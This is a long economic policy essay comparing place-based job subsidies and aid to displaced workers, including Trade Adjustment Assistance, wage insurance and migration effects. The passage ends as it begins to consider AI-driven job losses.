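California closed its enterprise zones in 2013 and replaced them with the California Competes Tax Credit. A firm applies by stating the credit it wants and the jobs and investment it promises. Officials rank the bids by cost relative to the jobs and investment promised, drop the expensive ones, and judge which remaining firms are least likely to go ahead without help. In the programme's first years, the average winner won a credit of $865,000 for pledging 101 jobs over five years, or about $8,600 per pledged job. It could claim the credit only after meeting its targets, and it had to keep the jobs for three more years or risk paying the money back.

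The ranking also let researchers compare firms on either side of the cut-off. Coughter, summarising a 2026 review by Freedman and Neumark, reports that each subsidised job led to roughly three additional jobs, with no evidence that these jobs had moved from other states. An earlier paper on the programme, *Combining Rules and Discretion in Economic Development Policy* (Freedman, Neumark and Khanna, 2021), found larger knock-on effects from awards outside manufacturing than within it, which is encouraging for places that depend on services.

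The credit is only loosely place-based. Officials gave some preference to areas with high poverty or unemployment, but these areas covered about a third of the state's ZIP codes, and firms elsewhere could win too. Discretionary awards also require skilled officials and protection from political pressure. Officials who look for the firms most likely to respond may end up favouring stronger places, because firms there have the best prospects.

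### What a job costs

Cash is not the only thing a government can offer a firm. It can send advisers to a small manufacturer, or have the local college train new staff for a particular employer at no charge. Bartik (2020), in *Using Place-Based Jobs Policies to Help Distressed Communities*, argues that services like these create jobs more cheaply than tax breaks do. In round numbers, his research puts a job at about:

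- $200,000 through typical tax breaks and cash incentives
- $140,000 if the firm gets the cash up front
- $80,000 through infrastructure such as access roads
- $40,000 through customised training
- $30,000 through advice to manufacturers

A general cut in business taxes costs about $2 million per job, because every firm gets it, including those with no plans to expand.

Services are cheaper because they give small firms something they would struggle to get themselves. A company with 40 employees cannot run its own training school, so a course that costs a college $5,000 per trainee may be worth much more than that to the company. A large company could have bought the same training itself. The benefits of services also last longer, since a welder trained for one employer can use the skill at another if the first closes.

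Austin and colleagues argued that the same amount of money brings more people into work where many are jobless. In distressed places, new jobs raise the share of people in work three times as much as in an average place, according to the Upjohn Institute, where Bartik works. On that reasoning, The Liberal Patriot's *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* argues that even cash incentives can repay their cost there, because ten years or more in a good job brings hundreds of thousands of dollars in benefits. Yet distressed places typically receive less than 15 percent of state development money.

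The programmes in this section compare as follows.

| Programme | Effect on local jobs | Public cost per job | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| State enterprise zones | No consistent gain | No meaningful figure | Many windfalls |
| First Empowerment Zones | Up 12 to 21 percent | $8,000 to $13,000, ignoring losses nearby | Nearby areas lost jobs; nothing known after 2000 |
| Opportunity Zones | Up 1.3 percent, mostly offset nearby | Not estimated | Few jobs for residents |
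| Deals for large US plants | About 1,500 in the plant's industry | $120,000 if the money decided every deal | Little wider growth |
| California Competes | About three per subsidised job | $8,600 per pledged job | May favour stronger places |
| British grants | Up 10 percent for ten more points of subsidy | $6,300 | No effect at large firms |
| German grants | Down 1 percent for each point cut | $19,000 | Jobs fell with the subsidy |

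The costs are not strictly comparable. Bartik's figures cover all the payments needed to create one lasting job, whereas the Californian figure counts pledges and leaves out jobs created indirectly. But the gap between $6,300 and $120,000 is probably too wide to come from these differences alone. The cheap programmes required firms to show that they would create jobs, or worked mainly through small firms. In the expensive deals, governments bid against each other for companies that could afford to build anyway.

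### Federal programmes since 2021

The Biden administration applied some of these lessons. In 2022 its Build Back Better Regional Challenge divided about $1 billion among 21 regional coalitions of governments, colleges and employers, each building up an industry it had chosen. Tech Hubs funded similar efforts in advanced technologies, and the Recompete pilot funded areas where unusually few people of prime working age had jobs. All three programs chose places by competition and let them combine training, sites and help for businesses, much as the first Empowerment Zones had.

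Equitable Growth describes the administration's programmes for distressed places as funded "at a pilot scale compared to the need". The Regional Challenge grants averaged just under $50 million, half of what an Empowerment Zone could receive in the 1990s, and had to cover whole regions instead of ten square miles. Any effects of grants this small will be hard to detect. The programmes are also too new to show whether their effects will last after the funding ends, and their future has depended on politics. In 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew a second round of Tech Hubs grants to rerun the competition.

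The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was much larger, offering tens of billions of dollars in grants for semiconductor factories as well as a tax credit. Coughter reports that early research on the act found that employment in the industry began to rise after the Senate passed a forerunner of the act, before any company had received money. Firms may have hired because they expected the government to commit to the industry, which is how a "big push" is supposed to work. They may also have been responding to the worldwide chip shortage at the time. Because the finding covers the whole industry, it does not show whether any particular town will benefit.

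Clean-energy projects could claim an extra tax credit for building in "energy communities", places that had depended on coal, oil or gas. This bonus resembled an Opportunity Zone more than an Empowerment Zone because any project that met the rules could claim it, including those that developers had already planned for the area. The 2025 tax law cut back the wind and solar credits that the bonus adds to. Wind and solar farms also employ many people during construction but very few afterwards.

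### Data centres

That problem is worse for data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Many American states try to attract them by waiving sales tax on the equipment inside. The following example uses invented numbers, but their proportions show why the cost per job depends so much on which jobs a government counts.

Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a data centre, including $1.5 billion on servers and other equipment. The state waives its 6 percent sales tax on the equipment, giving up $90 million. The project employs 1,500 workers during two years of construction and 100 once the centre is running.

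| What the state counts | Calculation | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Every job in the announcement | $90 million ÷ 1,600 | $56,000 per job |
| Permanent jobs only | $90 million ÷ 100 | $900,000 per job |
| Permanent jobs, with new equipment every five years for 20 years | $360 million ÷ 100 | $3.6 million per job |

The last line matters because servers wear out or become outdated, and an open-ended exemption covers their replacements too. Leaving out the construction workers is a little unfair, since they get two years' work. Counted in years of work instead of jobs, builders supply 3,000 and permanent staff 2,000 over 20 years, at a cost of $72,000 per year of work. The average plant deal that Slattery and Zidar studied would cost about $6,000 per year of work if its jobs lasted 20 years. Many of the builders will be specialists who travel from site to site, so local people may get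 only some of the construction work.

A state can reply that it has not lost the $90 million if the company would otherwise have built elsewhere, because it would never have collected that revenue, and the county can tax a very expensive building. This is the best argument for these exemptions, and it depends on how often they change where a company builds. Suppose the centre pays the county $10 million a year in property tax, or $200 million over the 20 years. If the exemption brought the centre, the state and county together are $200 million better off. If the centre would have come anyway, they are $360 million worse off. The policy breaks even only if it sways nearly two companies in three, while Bartik's work suggests that incentives usually sway no more than one in four.

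Data centres may be easier to sway with tax breaks than most employers, because a company can run its computers far from its customers. But they need land and a great deal of electricity, which limits where they can go. And once most states offer the exemption, none gains much advantage from it, though each still loses the revenue.

A state could limit the damage by exempting only the first purchase of equipment, or by capping the benefit per permanent job. It could also spend the money on customised training instead. At Bartik's cost of $40,000 a job, the $90 million from the first purchase alone would pay for enough training to create 2,250 jobs.

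## Does helping displaced workers directly do better?

A subsidised employer chooses whom to hire, and often that is not the person the old factory laid off. People-based aid pays for that person's training course, move or part of their lost wage. Almost by definition, it reaches the people who were hit, provided they claim it. For sixty years the main American attempt at this was a federal programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance.

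### Two years of training

Congress created the programme in 1962 to make lower tariffs easier to accept. Three or more laid-off workers, their union, their employer or a state career centre could petition the Department of Labor. An investigator then decided whether imports had cut the employer's sales, the employer had moved production abroad, or it had bought from or sold to a firm affected in either way. One approval covered everyone the plant laid off from up to a year before the petition until two years after the decision.

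An approved worker who enrolled in training could have the fees paid for up to three years and draw unemployment insurance throughout, instead of for the usual 26 weeks. The typical recipient got about $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year to live on.

People who choose two years in a classroom probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the effect of the training. Hyman (2018) addressed this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* Within an industry, the department assigned cases largely according to which investigator was free, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Similar groups of laid-off workers could therefore get different decisions by chance. Hyman tracked about 300,000 workers through their earnings records.

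Workers with an approved petition gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while training. Ten years after the decision, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without approval. A third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from being employed more often. But the yearly gain shrank over time and was gone by the tenth year.

It shrank only in states where the training was short. Hyman suspects that short courses taught skills employers soon stopped wanting, which is plausible because people trained for jobs such as computer operator, transcribing-machine operator and office clerk. Clerks are now a large group among the exposed workers whom Manning and Aguirre expect to cope badly with losing their jobs. This is a reason for caution about the new federal Workforce Pell grants for short job-training courses, which colleges were seeking approval to offer in August 2026,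 according to PBS News' *Students see openings to afford short-term job training with Pell grant expansion* (2026).

The earnings gain was almost twice as large for people laid off in counties with high unemployment. Approval made these workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. Those who moved account for most of the extra earnings, though they may have been more employable to begin with.

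The size of the gain is harder to believe than its pattern. The $50,000 is an average over everyone approved, including people who never enrolled, and take-up is only 25 to 45 percent by one estimate. Unless far more people in Hyman's sample enrolled, or those who didn't enroll also gained, trainees must have gained over $100,000 each on average. These workers had earned about $27,000 a year before the layoff.

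The official evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), was much less favorable. It matched participants with similar unemployed people and estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. But it followed people for only four years. Trainees spent much of that time in class, and many then looked for work during the Great Recession. Four years is too short to earn back two years of lost pay, so I expect the figure would look better over ten. Even Hyman's estimate of the social return is only 0 to 9 percent a year, depending on how much harm the taxes that fund the program do.

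### Most workers never got it

The programme's bigger failure was that it reached too few workers. Researchers attribute as many as 2 million lost jobs to Chinese imports. The programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Having to prove that imports caused their job losses kept many people out. In the programme's first six years, officials received 26 petitions and approved none.

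The towns got even less. A fund for places hurt by the 1990s trade agreement with Mexico and Canada received under $45 million in all and took more than three years to start paying out.

Congress let the whole programme lapse on July 1, 2022, and the Department of Labor has been unable to approve anyone since. By March 2025 it had 1,147 undecided petitions covering 192,296 workers, according to the department's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025). About 1,925 Electrolux employees in Tennessee who had been approved also got nothing, because they still had their jobs on the day the programme closed.

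### Topping up a lower wage

Many people of 55 do not want to spend two years retraining. From 2009 the programme offered workers aged 50 and over another choice, wage insurance, which paid them part of the difference if their new job paid less than the old one:

yearly top-up = ½ × (old yearly pay − new yearly pay)

Payments stopped after two years or $10,000, whichever came first, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000. A machinist who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive half the difference, or $5,000 a year, and would reach the $10,000 limit after exactly two years.

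The two years began when the worker found a job or used up ordinary unemployment insurance (usually after six months), whichever came first, so a long job search reduced the total payment. If the machinist took a year to find that job, only 18 months of payments would remain, worth $7,500.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which could hide part of the effect of wage insurance, so they subtracted the change at 50 among workers whose petitions had failed. Their sample had 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

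Being eligible raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but workers just too young to qualify had caught up by the fourth. By then, the eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the top-ups, than the younger group, which had earned about $69,000. They did not end up in worse-paid jobs. Employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for longer, so going back sooner seems to have made up for being less choosy.

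The scheme also paid for itself. It cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, and the government got back about $10,800 in extra tax and unused unemployment benefits. More than half of that came from the unused benefits. These workers could draw benefits for an unusually long time, so a similar scheme for workers with shorter entitlements would save less. The extra tax alone would still have covered the cost.

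The scheme added nearly a third of a year of work per eligible worker, at a cost of about $10,000 per extra year of work before counting any savings. By comparison, if subsidies sway one firm in four, the average American plant deal costs about $24,000 per year of work, even when the jobs last twenty years.

A national scheme might not do as well, for two reasons. First, fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for this one, so employers had no reason to react to it. The scheme's evaluators warn in Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants had a subsidy. Second, if a 51-year-old with a top-up gets a job that a 49-year-old would otherwise have had, the employment gap between them widens even though no more people are working.

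Eligibility rules also matter. A Canadian trial paid 75 percent of the gap between workers' old and new wages, but only if they found full-time work within 26 weeks, and it had modest effects. Over 40 percent of the eligible Americans who went back to work took longer than 26 weeks.

### Training for a particular industry

Sector training prepares people for jobs that local employers in one industry, such as health care or computing, are trying to fill. Providers usually screen applicants, train them for a recognised qualification and help with problems such as childcare. Sector training has the best evidence of any kind of adult training, because several providers assigned places by lottery.

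Lawrence Katz and co-authors reviewed these trials in 2022 and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent after the training, mostly because people got into better-paid industries and occupations. In San Antonio's Project QUEST, which pays for long courses at community colleges, participants were still earning more than the control group eleven years after they joined. That fits Hyman's finding that the gains from longer training last.

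These trials mostly enrolled people on low wages. A $40,000 clinic job after a course may be a fine result for them but a large pay cut for a machinist who loses a $60,000 job at 52. The programs also screened applicants, so the results apply only to those who passed.

### Grants for moving

Trade Adjustment Assistance covered 90 percent of the cost of moving for a new job, yet job-search and moving grants together made up less than 0.1 percent of its spending. Too few workers used the grants to show much about their effects.

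Germany pays similar grants through its employment offices, some of which promote them much harder than others. In a 2017 study, Marco Caliendo and co-authors used those differences to estimate the effect of moving with a grant. They found that unemployed people who did so got better-paid and more stable jobs than they would have otherwise. The study was not a randomised trial, and it covers only people willing to move.

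In the hardest-hit American counties, training seems to have led far more people to move than moving grants did. This suggests that many stayed because they had no good job to go to, and less because of the cost of moving. Wage insurance had no effect on moving, which is unsurprising for 50-year-old workers.

### The same three tests

The table applies the tests used for place-based policy to both kinds of aid.

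| Aid | Did it help the people who were hit? | Did the gain outlast the money? | Who may have lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Yes, but few got it | For some years, longer with longer courses | Other jobseekers nearby |
| Wage insurance | Yes, from age 50 | Extra earnings yes, extra employment no | Slightly younger jobseekers |
| Sector training | Rarely aimed at them | Eleven years in one programme | Applicants without the qualification |
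| US wartime plants | Mainly men who grew up there and stayed | Yes, for decades | Towns whose factories moved |
| Opportunity Zones | Few of the jobs went to residents | Not yet known | Neighbouring poor areas |

Aid to individuals does clearly better on the first test. The best public investments do better on the second, because nothing in the first three rows has been shown to produce gains that last as long as those from the wartime plants.

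The third test is harder for individual aid to pass than it looks. If a town with 200 jobseekers and 50 vacancies trains 50 people, all of them may find work, but 150 people will still be without a job. Comparing the trained with the untrained would make the program look very successful. If nobody leaves the town, training can do little more than determine who gets the vacancies. The trainees Hyman studied often left the area or the industry, so they were probably not just taking jobs that other local jobseekers would have filled.

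### Helping a whole workforce at once

Some governments respond to a closure by offering the town training, advice and money for new businesses as one package. The OECD studied eight international cases for *Place-based policies for displaced workers* (2025) and is concerned that the damage spreads to suppliers and local shops. Help offered only to the factory's own workers misses the people who work at those businesses.

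The European Union has separate funds for displaced workers and for struggling regions. Its Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps pay for retraining, job-search advice and moving allowances, usually after at least 200 people lose their jobs. Its Just Transition Fund, worth about 17.5 billion euros in 2018 prices for 2021 to 2027, is open only to areas that depend on coal or other heavily polluting industries, and can pay for retraining as well as for new small firms. Germany has promised its coal regions up to 40 billion euros by 2038, alongside payments that support older coal workers until they retire. Südekum (2022), in *Proactive Regional Policy*, describes the coal exit as Germany's biggest case of such regional policy. Germany is still spending the coal money, so it is too early to test whether the gains last.

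What Works Growth reviewed support after mass layoffs and found little information on cost-effectiveness and no British study that met its standards, even though such packages can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. When it compared two area-based programmes, the smaller one seemed better value for the workers who had lost their jobs, while the larger one may have done more for everyone else.

The aftermath of the carmaker MG Rover's collapse in April 2005 is an example of a good outcome. About 6,000 people lost their jobs at its Longbridge plant in Birmingham. The government announced a package of around £150 million, with money for retraining, redundancy pay and suppliers. Some of the most useful help had started five years earlier, when BMW sold the company and a regional task force began helping suppliers find other customers. By the time Rover failed, many suppliers no longer depended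 on it.

David Bailey and co-authors surveyed former Rover workers three years after the closure. About nine in ten had work again, but their pay averaged over £5,000 a year less than before. Nobody knows how they would have done without the package. They lived in a large city, and Britain's economy grew for most of those three years, so there were plenty of vacancies. Helping workers find jobs would have been much harder after a closure of the same size in a small town.

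### When each kind of aid needs the other

Even if every laid-off worker found a good job in the next county, the town would still lose the plant's property tax. Suppose the plant paid $2 million of the town's $10 million annual budget. The council must then cut spending by a fifth or charge everyone else 25 percent more, and either gives people another reason to leave. Retraining and wage top-ups do not replace that revenue, but a new employer or a national grant to the council could.

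Training and aid to employers work best together when they target the same jobs. A subsidised plant hires from elsewhere if local people lack the training, and people trained for a plant that never opens leave or wait. A government can link the two by paying for a course only after an employer has described the jobs and agreed to interview those who finish. This works for jobs that will open within a year or two, but a science park promised for 2035 doesn't help someone choosing a course today.

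Wage insurance suits the early stage because it can start the week someone takes a new job, while a rail link or college takes years. In the meantime, the top-ups keep some spending in local shops. Hyman and his co-authors found that wage insurance worked about as well where unemployment was high as where it was low. Because eligible workers cluster in certain places and the scheme does not make them move, they suggest that governments could target it by place.

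Helping displaced workers sometimes conflicts with helping their region. Long training helped people in the worst-hit counties partly by enabling them to move away, and those who left were the kind of workers a new employer would have wanted. A council trying to attract such an employer might reasonably prefer shorter courses for nearby jobs, even where a longer course would do more for the person taking it.

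## Does aid to places keep workers from better jobs elsewhere?

Critics of place-based policy often conflate three complaints: that aid stops people moving to better jobs, that it keeps workers in dying industries, and that it takes jobs from neighbouring towns. Each needs its own evidence, because a policy can have one of these effects without the others. A grant that moves a warehouse across a county line takes jobs from the next county without trapping any workers. A subsidy that keeps an old mill open may hold workers in a dying industry but take no jobs from nearby towns.

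### How aid could trap people

Suppose a 22-year-old can earn $30,000 in a declining town or $38,000 in a growing city, and would want $7,000 a year to make up for living far from family. They move, because the city leaves them $1,000 a year better off. If the government tops up wages in the town by $2,000 a year, they stay. They are better off in their own view, but taxpayers pay $2,000 a year and the country loses about $8,000 a year of output. The lost output comes to $320,000 over a 40-year career, compared with $80,000 for a 55-year-old with ten years left to work.

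Aid that keeps parents from moving to better jobs can also hurt their children. Most people like to live near where they grew up, and Zabek (2020), in *Local Ties in Spatial Equilibrium*, argues that parents deciding whether to move consider their own attachments but not the ones their children will form. If aid keeps a family in Dayton, Ohio, when it would otherwise have moved to Dallas, the children become attached to a place with fewer good jobs.

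In Zabek's model, a place whose productivity halves loses 28 percent of its people at first and 45 percent eventually, with half of the further decline taking 65 years. A permanent subsidy would keep extra people there for good, so Zabek considers it undesirable. The results instead support subsidizing fast-growing places such as Dallas or Houston. Such a subsidy draws in so many workers that real incomes rise even in the places that pay for it, because the newcomers produce more and the employers they left must compete harder for staff. That conclusion depends on the simplifying assumptions that everyone works, so aid cannot bring a jobless person into employment, and that homes are as easy to build in Los Angeles as in Houston.

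### How many people leave without aid

Aid can keep people from better jobs elsewhere only if they would otherwise leave. Zabek finds that half of American-born adults live within 50 miles of their birthplace and a quarter live within ten. Struggling places have an especially high share of residents born nearby, because few outsiders move in.

Zabek compared commuting zones where more than 60 percent of workers were born in the state with zones where fewer were. In the zones with fewer locals, a 1 percent change in predicted employment in the 1980s changed the population by about 1.5 percent. In the zones with more locals, the change was 0.4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, the zones with fewer locals lost about 0.8 percent of their population. The zones with more locals lost hardly anyone, but the share of adults working or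 looking for work fell by 0.8 percentage points and wages fell by about 0.6 percent.

Immigrant numbers fell more, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *Trading Places*, found that this did little to help trade-hit areas adjust.

Over longer periods people do respond to job losses, but much of the response is that fewer people move in. In the worker records that Autor and colleagues followed, the shortfall in arrivals reached about 1 percent of a highly exposed zone's working-age population after ten years. If aid reverses that pattern, its main effect on migration will be to attract more newcomers. They may be giving up better jobs elsewhere, which can also be a real loss to the country, but that is a different problem from keeping current residents from leaving.

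Americans also move less than they used to, but aid to declining regions is an unlikely cause. In *Fast Locations and Slowing Labor Mobility*, Coate and Mangum (2019) attribute most of the decline not explained by ageing to stronger attachment to home in places that once grew quickly by attracting outsiders. Regional aid was meant to help few of these places.

### Why people stay

An old explanation for why less-educated workers stay put is that moving costs them more. Notowidigdo (2020), in *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks*, tested it on 215 American metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2000, using the shift-share method to predict how much employment each area would gain or lose. In areas with unusually good employment shocks, a further 1 percent rise in predicted employment increased the population by almost 4 percent. In areas with unusually bad shocks, a further 1 percent fall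 led to no measurable drop in population.

Rents and house prices, by contrast, fell about as much after a bad shock as they rose after a good one. This is because builders put up new houses when a city booms, but nobody pulls them down when it shrinks, so rents drop until people are willing to stay. For each 1 percent of employment that an area was expected to lose, rents fell by about 0.8 percent and spending on food stamps and cash welfare rose by 2.4 percent.

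Notowidigdo then fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that, after a tenth of a city's workers have left, the next person to leave faces a moving cost of about 17 percent of a year's income, whether or not they went to college. Cheap housing accounts for most of both groups' reluctance to leave. Benefits account for most of the difference in reluctance between the groups, since they replace more of what a low-paid worker loses.

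People-based aid can therefore keep people in place too. People can get food stamps wherever they live, but the benefits matter more where wages have collapsed. When Notowidigdo simulated replacing these benefits with subsidies that halved the cost of moving, more of the less-educated workers left. But those who stayed would have lost their safety net, which is a serious harm to accept to get others to move.

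The explanation is limited because the model treats everyone as a renter, and a homeowner whose house has lost half its value doesn't benefit from cheaper housing as a renter does. It also fits the China shock less well, since benefits for people on low incomes barely rose in the places that Chinese imports hit hardest.

Housing costs also matter in the places workers might move to. Ganong and Shoag (2017), in *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?*, compared pay in the New York area with pay in the Deep South.

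| Extra income in the New York area | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, before housing costs | +38% | +46% |
| Lawyers, after housing costs | +39% | +39% |
| Janitors, before housing costs | +84% | +28% |
| Janitors, after housing costs | +70% | −7% |

By 2010, housing took 52 percent of a janitor's income in the New York area and 21 percent of a lawyer's. On those figures, a janitor who earned $25,000 in the Deep South would earn $32,000 near New York but have about $15,400 left after housing, compared with about $16,500 at home.

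The pattern holds beyond these two jobs. In the 1930s workers at every skill level moved towards richer areas. By the late 1990s only college graduates still did, while less-educated workers were, if anything, moving away. Ganong and Shoag blame land-use rules. They counted state court decisions that mention "land use" and found that the gap between rich and poor states began to close more slowly after 1985 only among states where such cases had already been common in the 1960s.

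After paying rent, then, many laid-off workers would be no better off in a rich city, even with a better job. But this only partly answers the critics, because workers can also move to growing cities where homes are cheap.

### What happened where governments gave aid

The clearest evidence that aid can keep people from moving away comes from southern Italy, where Cerrato and Filippucci found that aided areas gained jobs mainly because fewer people left. The case was extreme, though, because millions of southerners were moving north at the time, which left a lot of migration for aid to slow.

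American evidence on departures is thinner. Some cities promise to pay the college tuition of young people who grow up there. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Research shows place-based scholarship programs reduce out-migration*, eight such schemes reduced out-migration from their local labour markets by about 1.7 percent for at least three years, and by more among households with school-age children. The institute expects employment to rise by a similar percentage, which makes sense only if the 1.7 percent is a share of the whole population. That is a sizeable effect, but it is hard to call it harmful, because the families who stayed had their children's college tuition paid, and the children could use their education to leave.

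Zabek simulated how different kinds of places respond to a wage subsidy that starts at 10 percent of pay and shrinks by 4 percent a year. The table shows the immediate changes.

| Residents born locally | Change in population | Change in residents' real income |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent, as in a fast-growing city | +6.6% | +1.6% |
| 80 percent, as in Dayton or Buffalo | +6.9% | +7.9% |

Zabek concludes that aid to depressed places only slightly distorts where people live. The table supports the narrower claim that the subsidy changes the population by about the same amount in both places but benefits Dayton's residents nearly five times as much. Keeping or attracting an extra 7 percent of a city's population is not a trivial side effect, even though it shrinks to about 1 percent after fifty years as the subsidy fades.

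The harm from discouraging moves depends on which workers the aid keeps in place. The 2 or 3 percent of people who change region in a typical year are more likely than others to be young and well educated, and the young have the most years to benefit from moving. A scheme that offers school-leavers a subsidised first job could therefore delay many moves, while one aimed at workers over 50 would delay few.

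### Who gains when someone leaves

Zabek cites two studies, by Shoag and Carollo and by Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson, in which young people earned more after moving away from their birthplace. Older workers have less reason to move. Huttunen, Møen and Salvanes found that people who lose their jobs tend to move closer to their birthplace, and other research suggests that living near one's parents helps with finding work. A worker who moves home after a layoff may find few jobs there but have someone to look after the children.

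Timothy Bartik argues that when people leave a town, local jobs disappear roughly in proportion, because those who leave stop shopping and paying rent there and house prices fall (reported in CityLab, 2019). This contradicts the assumption, sometimes made by critics of aid, that departures help those who remain by leaving fewer people to compete for each job. Departures also leave the town with less tax revenue for its schools and services.

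Howard, in *The Migration Accelerator*, finds that when migrants arrive in an American city, its unemployment falls for several years because the newcomers need homes. Builders hire, and rising house prices let existing owners borrow and spend more. Howard estimates that migration makes local shocks about a third larger. If the same holds when people leave, a closure that would eliminate 900 jobs in a town if nobody moved would eliminate 1,200 once people start leaving.

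It is less certain that losing people raises a town's unemployment, since Howard measured cities that gained people, and a shrinking town may have few building jobs left to lose. The idea also seems to conflict with Blanchard and Katz, who found that a state's unemployment returned to normal as workers left. Both could be true if departures deepen a slump at first and ease it later. Howard's finding supports the critics in one respect, since people whom aid keeps in Dayton don't create work for builders in Dallas.

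### Keeping old firms alive

A government can also keep workers from better jobs by paying a failing employer to retain them. The evidence on such rescues is mostly indirect, drawn from how industries shrink when firms get little or no special help.

Barreto and colleagues studied firms in eight Western European countries that faced import competition. Within shrinking industries, the job losses were mainly at firms that paid less than the industry norm, which were usually smaller and less productive. Within growing industries, the better-paying firms did most of the hiring. They also cite a study of twelve European countries in which Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen credited Chinese competition with about 14 percent of Europe's productivity growth between 2000 and 2007. Some of that growth came from firms improving and some from workers moving to better firms.

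A subsidy that saves the weakest firms works against the second of these and can also keep workers exposed to the next round of losses. In the United States, lower-paid factory workers were less likely than higher-paid ones to leave manufacturing after the China shock, and they lost more because imports kept hurting the industries they stayed in. They were stuck there even without a subsidy, and rescuing their firms would have kept them there longer.

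A long rescue would hurt young workers most. If governments had paid the factories hit by Chinese imports to keep recruiting, many young people would have started their careers in an industry that kept shrinking for another decade. Some would have earned more for a while, but they would have been laid off later, with skills that fewer employers wanted.

Delaying layoffs is more useful when a firm's trouble is temporary. Layoffs cost workers far more in a slump, so keeping a sound firm open through a recession can spare its workers a large loss. Delay can also give firms time to prepare, as it did for MG Rover's suppliers.

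Support for new or growing employers has a better, though uneven, record. Italy's high-technology factories and the American war plants brought lasting gains, but the jobs that British grants added at small manufacturers may disappear when the machinery is next replaced. Barreto and colleagues describe how governments have moved from backing a few "national champions" to building skills, finance and infrastructure that a whole sector can use. If an employer fails, its workers can take their skills elsewhere, but the subsidy to that employer is lost.

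### Jobs taken from the neighbours

Spatial shifting is the easiest of the three complaints to test, and the estimates range from nothing to nearly everything.

| Programme | Where researchers looked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| British enterprise zones, 1980s | Businesses inside the zones | 50 to 80 percent had moved in from outside |
| First US Empowerment Zones | Areas bordering the zones | Losses that could nearly match the gains |
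| US Opportunity Zones | Neighbouring poor districts | Losses equal to 83 percent of the gain in jobs |
| West German border zone | Towns just outside | Sizeable losses and a small net gain |
| Southern Italy's industrial programme | The rest of Italy | Losses equal to about half of the southern gain in output |
| British regional grants | Ineligible areas nearby | No sign of losses |
| German regional grants | Other regions | No evidence of losses |
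| California Competes | Other states | No evidence of losses |

Shifting is worst when a firm can move a short way, collect the aid and keep its customers and staff, which is easy if the zone is only a few streets wide. The three programmes with no measured losses covered larger areas or vetted the firms.

A study that finds no evidence of losses may have missed them, because losses are harder to detect when they are spread across more places. Suppose a subsidised factory wins orders from its rivals, which then cut 1,000 jobs. If the rivals are in ten neighbouring districts, each district loses 100 jobs and researchers will probably notice. If they are scattered over 400 districts, each loses only two or three. The Italian estimate does count losses across the whole country, but it needed a model to do so.

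Shifting work to a place that needs it more can still be worthwhile, but the districts around Opportunity Zones that suffered losses were also poor.

### Designs that let people go

Some of the harm is avoidable, though most of the remedies cost something.

Zabek's subsidy loses 4 percent of its value each year, so a top-up that began at $4,000 per worker would be worth about $2,700 after ten years and $520 after fifty. Because the decline is gradual, nobody faces a sudden loss, and if the government announces the schedule at the start, a 22-year-old can see that the extra pay will not last a whole career. But the number of subsidised jobs may also fall, as it did when Germany cut its grants. Phasing out aid suits wage subsidies better than roads or colleges, which need maintenance for as long as people use them.

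Barreto and colleagues recommend recognising professional licences more widely and letting people who move keep their place in the queue for social housing. Austria offers unemployed people allowances of up to 260 euros a month for travel and 400 euros a month for a second home, so they can try a job in another region without giving up their current home.

Rules that exclude newcomers can discourage residents from leaving for better jobs. Kline and Moretti's idea of paying only people who have lived in an area for five years would penalise a resident who leaves for a job and later returns. A government could reduce the penalty by letting people keep their eligibility for a couple of years after they leave.

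A subsidy paid only for jobs a firm adds gives little help to failing firms and more to growing ones. The count should cover all of a company's sites, so a firm that closes a plant with 100 workers in one town and opens one with 120 in the aided town should get credit for 20 jobs. This rule would still credit jobs a firm gains by taking business from a rival. It would also deny help to sound firms in a bad recession, so they need a separate, temporary scheme.

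Ganong and Shoag's janitor would gain by moving if New York were cheaper to live in. Looser planning rules there would help such a worker more than ending aid to their home town, which would lower their income without making the move more affordable. Moving grants alone could push up rents where homes are scarce, and some of the money would then go to landlords. Barreto and colleagues doubt that removing any single barrier would get many people moving, so a government that wants workers to have a real choice would have to tackle housing, childcare and moving costs together.

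## Would these policies work where AI is the cause?

Nearly all the evidence on local aid comes from places that lost factories, farms or mines. AI may take different jobs from different people, perhaps much faster. Researchers have measured little local job loss from recent AI, so they have no aid programme for an AI-hit region to evaluate. Policymakers have to start from the older cases and adjust for the differences. Some of these differences strengthen the case for helping places, and others weaken it.

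### Losses in a few places or everywhere

AI exposure is spread far more evenly across regions than exposure to Chinese imports was. The policy implications depend on which of the exposed jobs disappear. A hypothetical region with 70,000 jobs, 100,000 working-age residents and 3,000 people looking for work has an unemployment rate of 4.1 percent.

In the first scenario, AI removes half of the vulnerable office jobs, those whose holders Manning and Aguirre expect to cope badly with losing them. Vulnerable office jobs make up 3.9 percent of all jobs in the average American area and 6.9 percent in the area with the highest share. In the second scenario, AI removes half of all the jobs in which it could do at least half of the tasks. EIG estimates that these are 27 percent of jobs nationally, and its most exposed areas have about 1.2 times the average exposure. Both scenarios assume that half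 of the jobs in each group go, because exposure does not show how many will.

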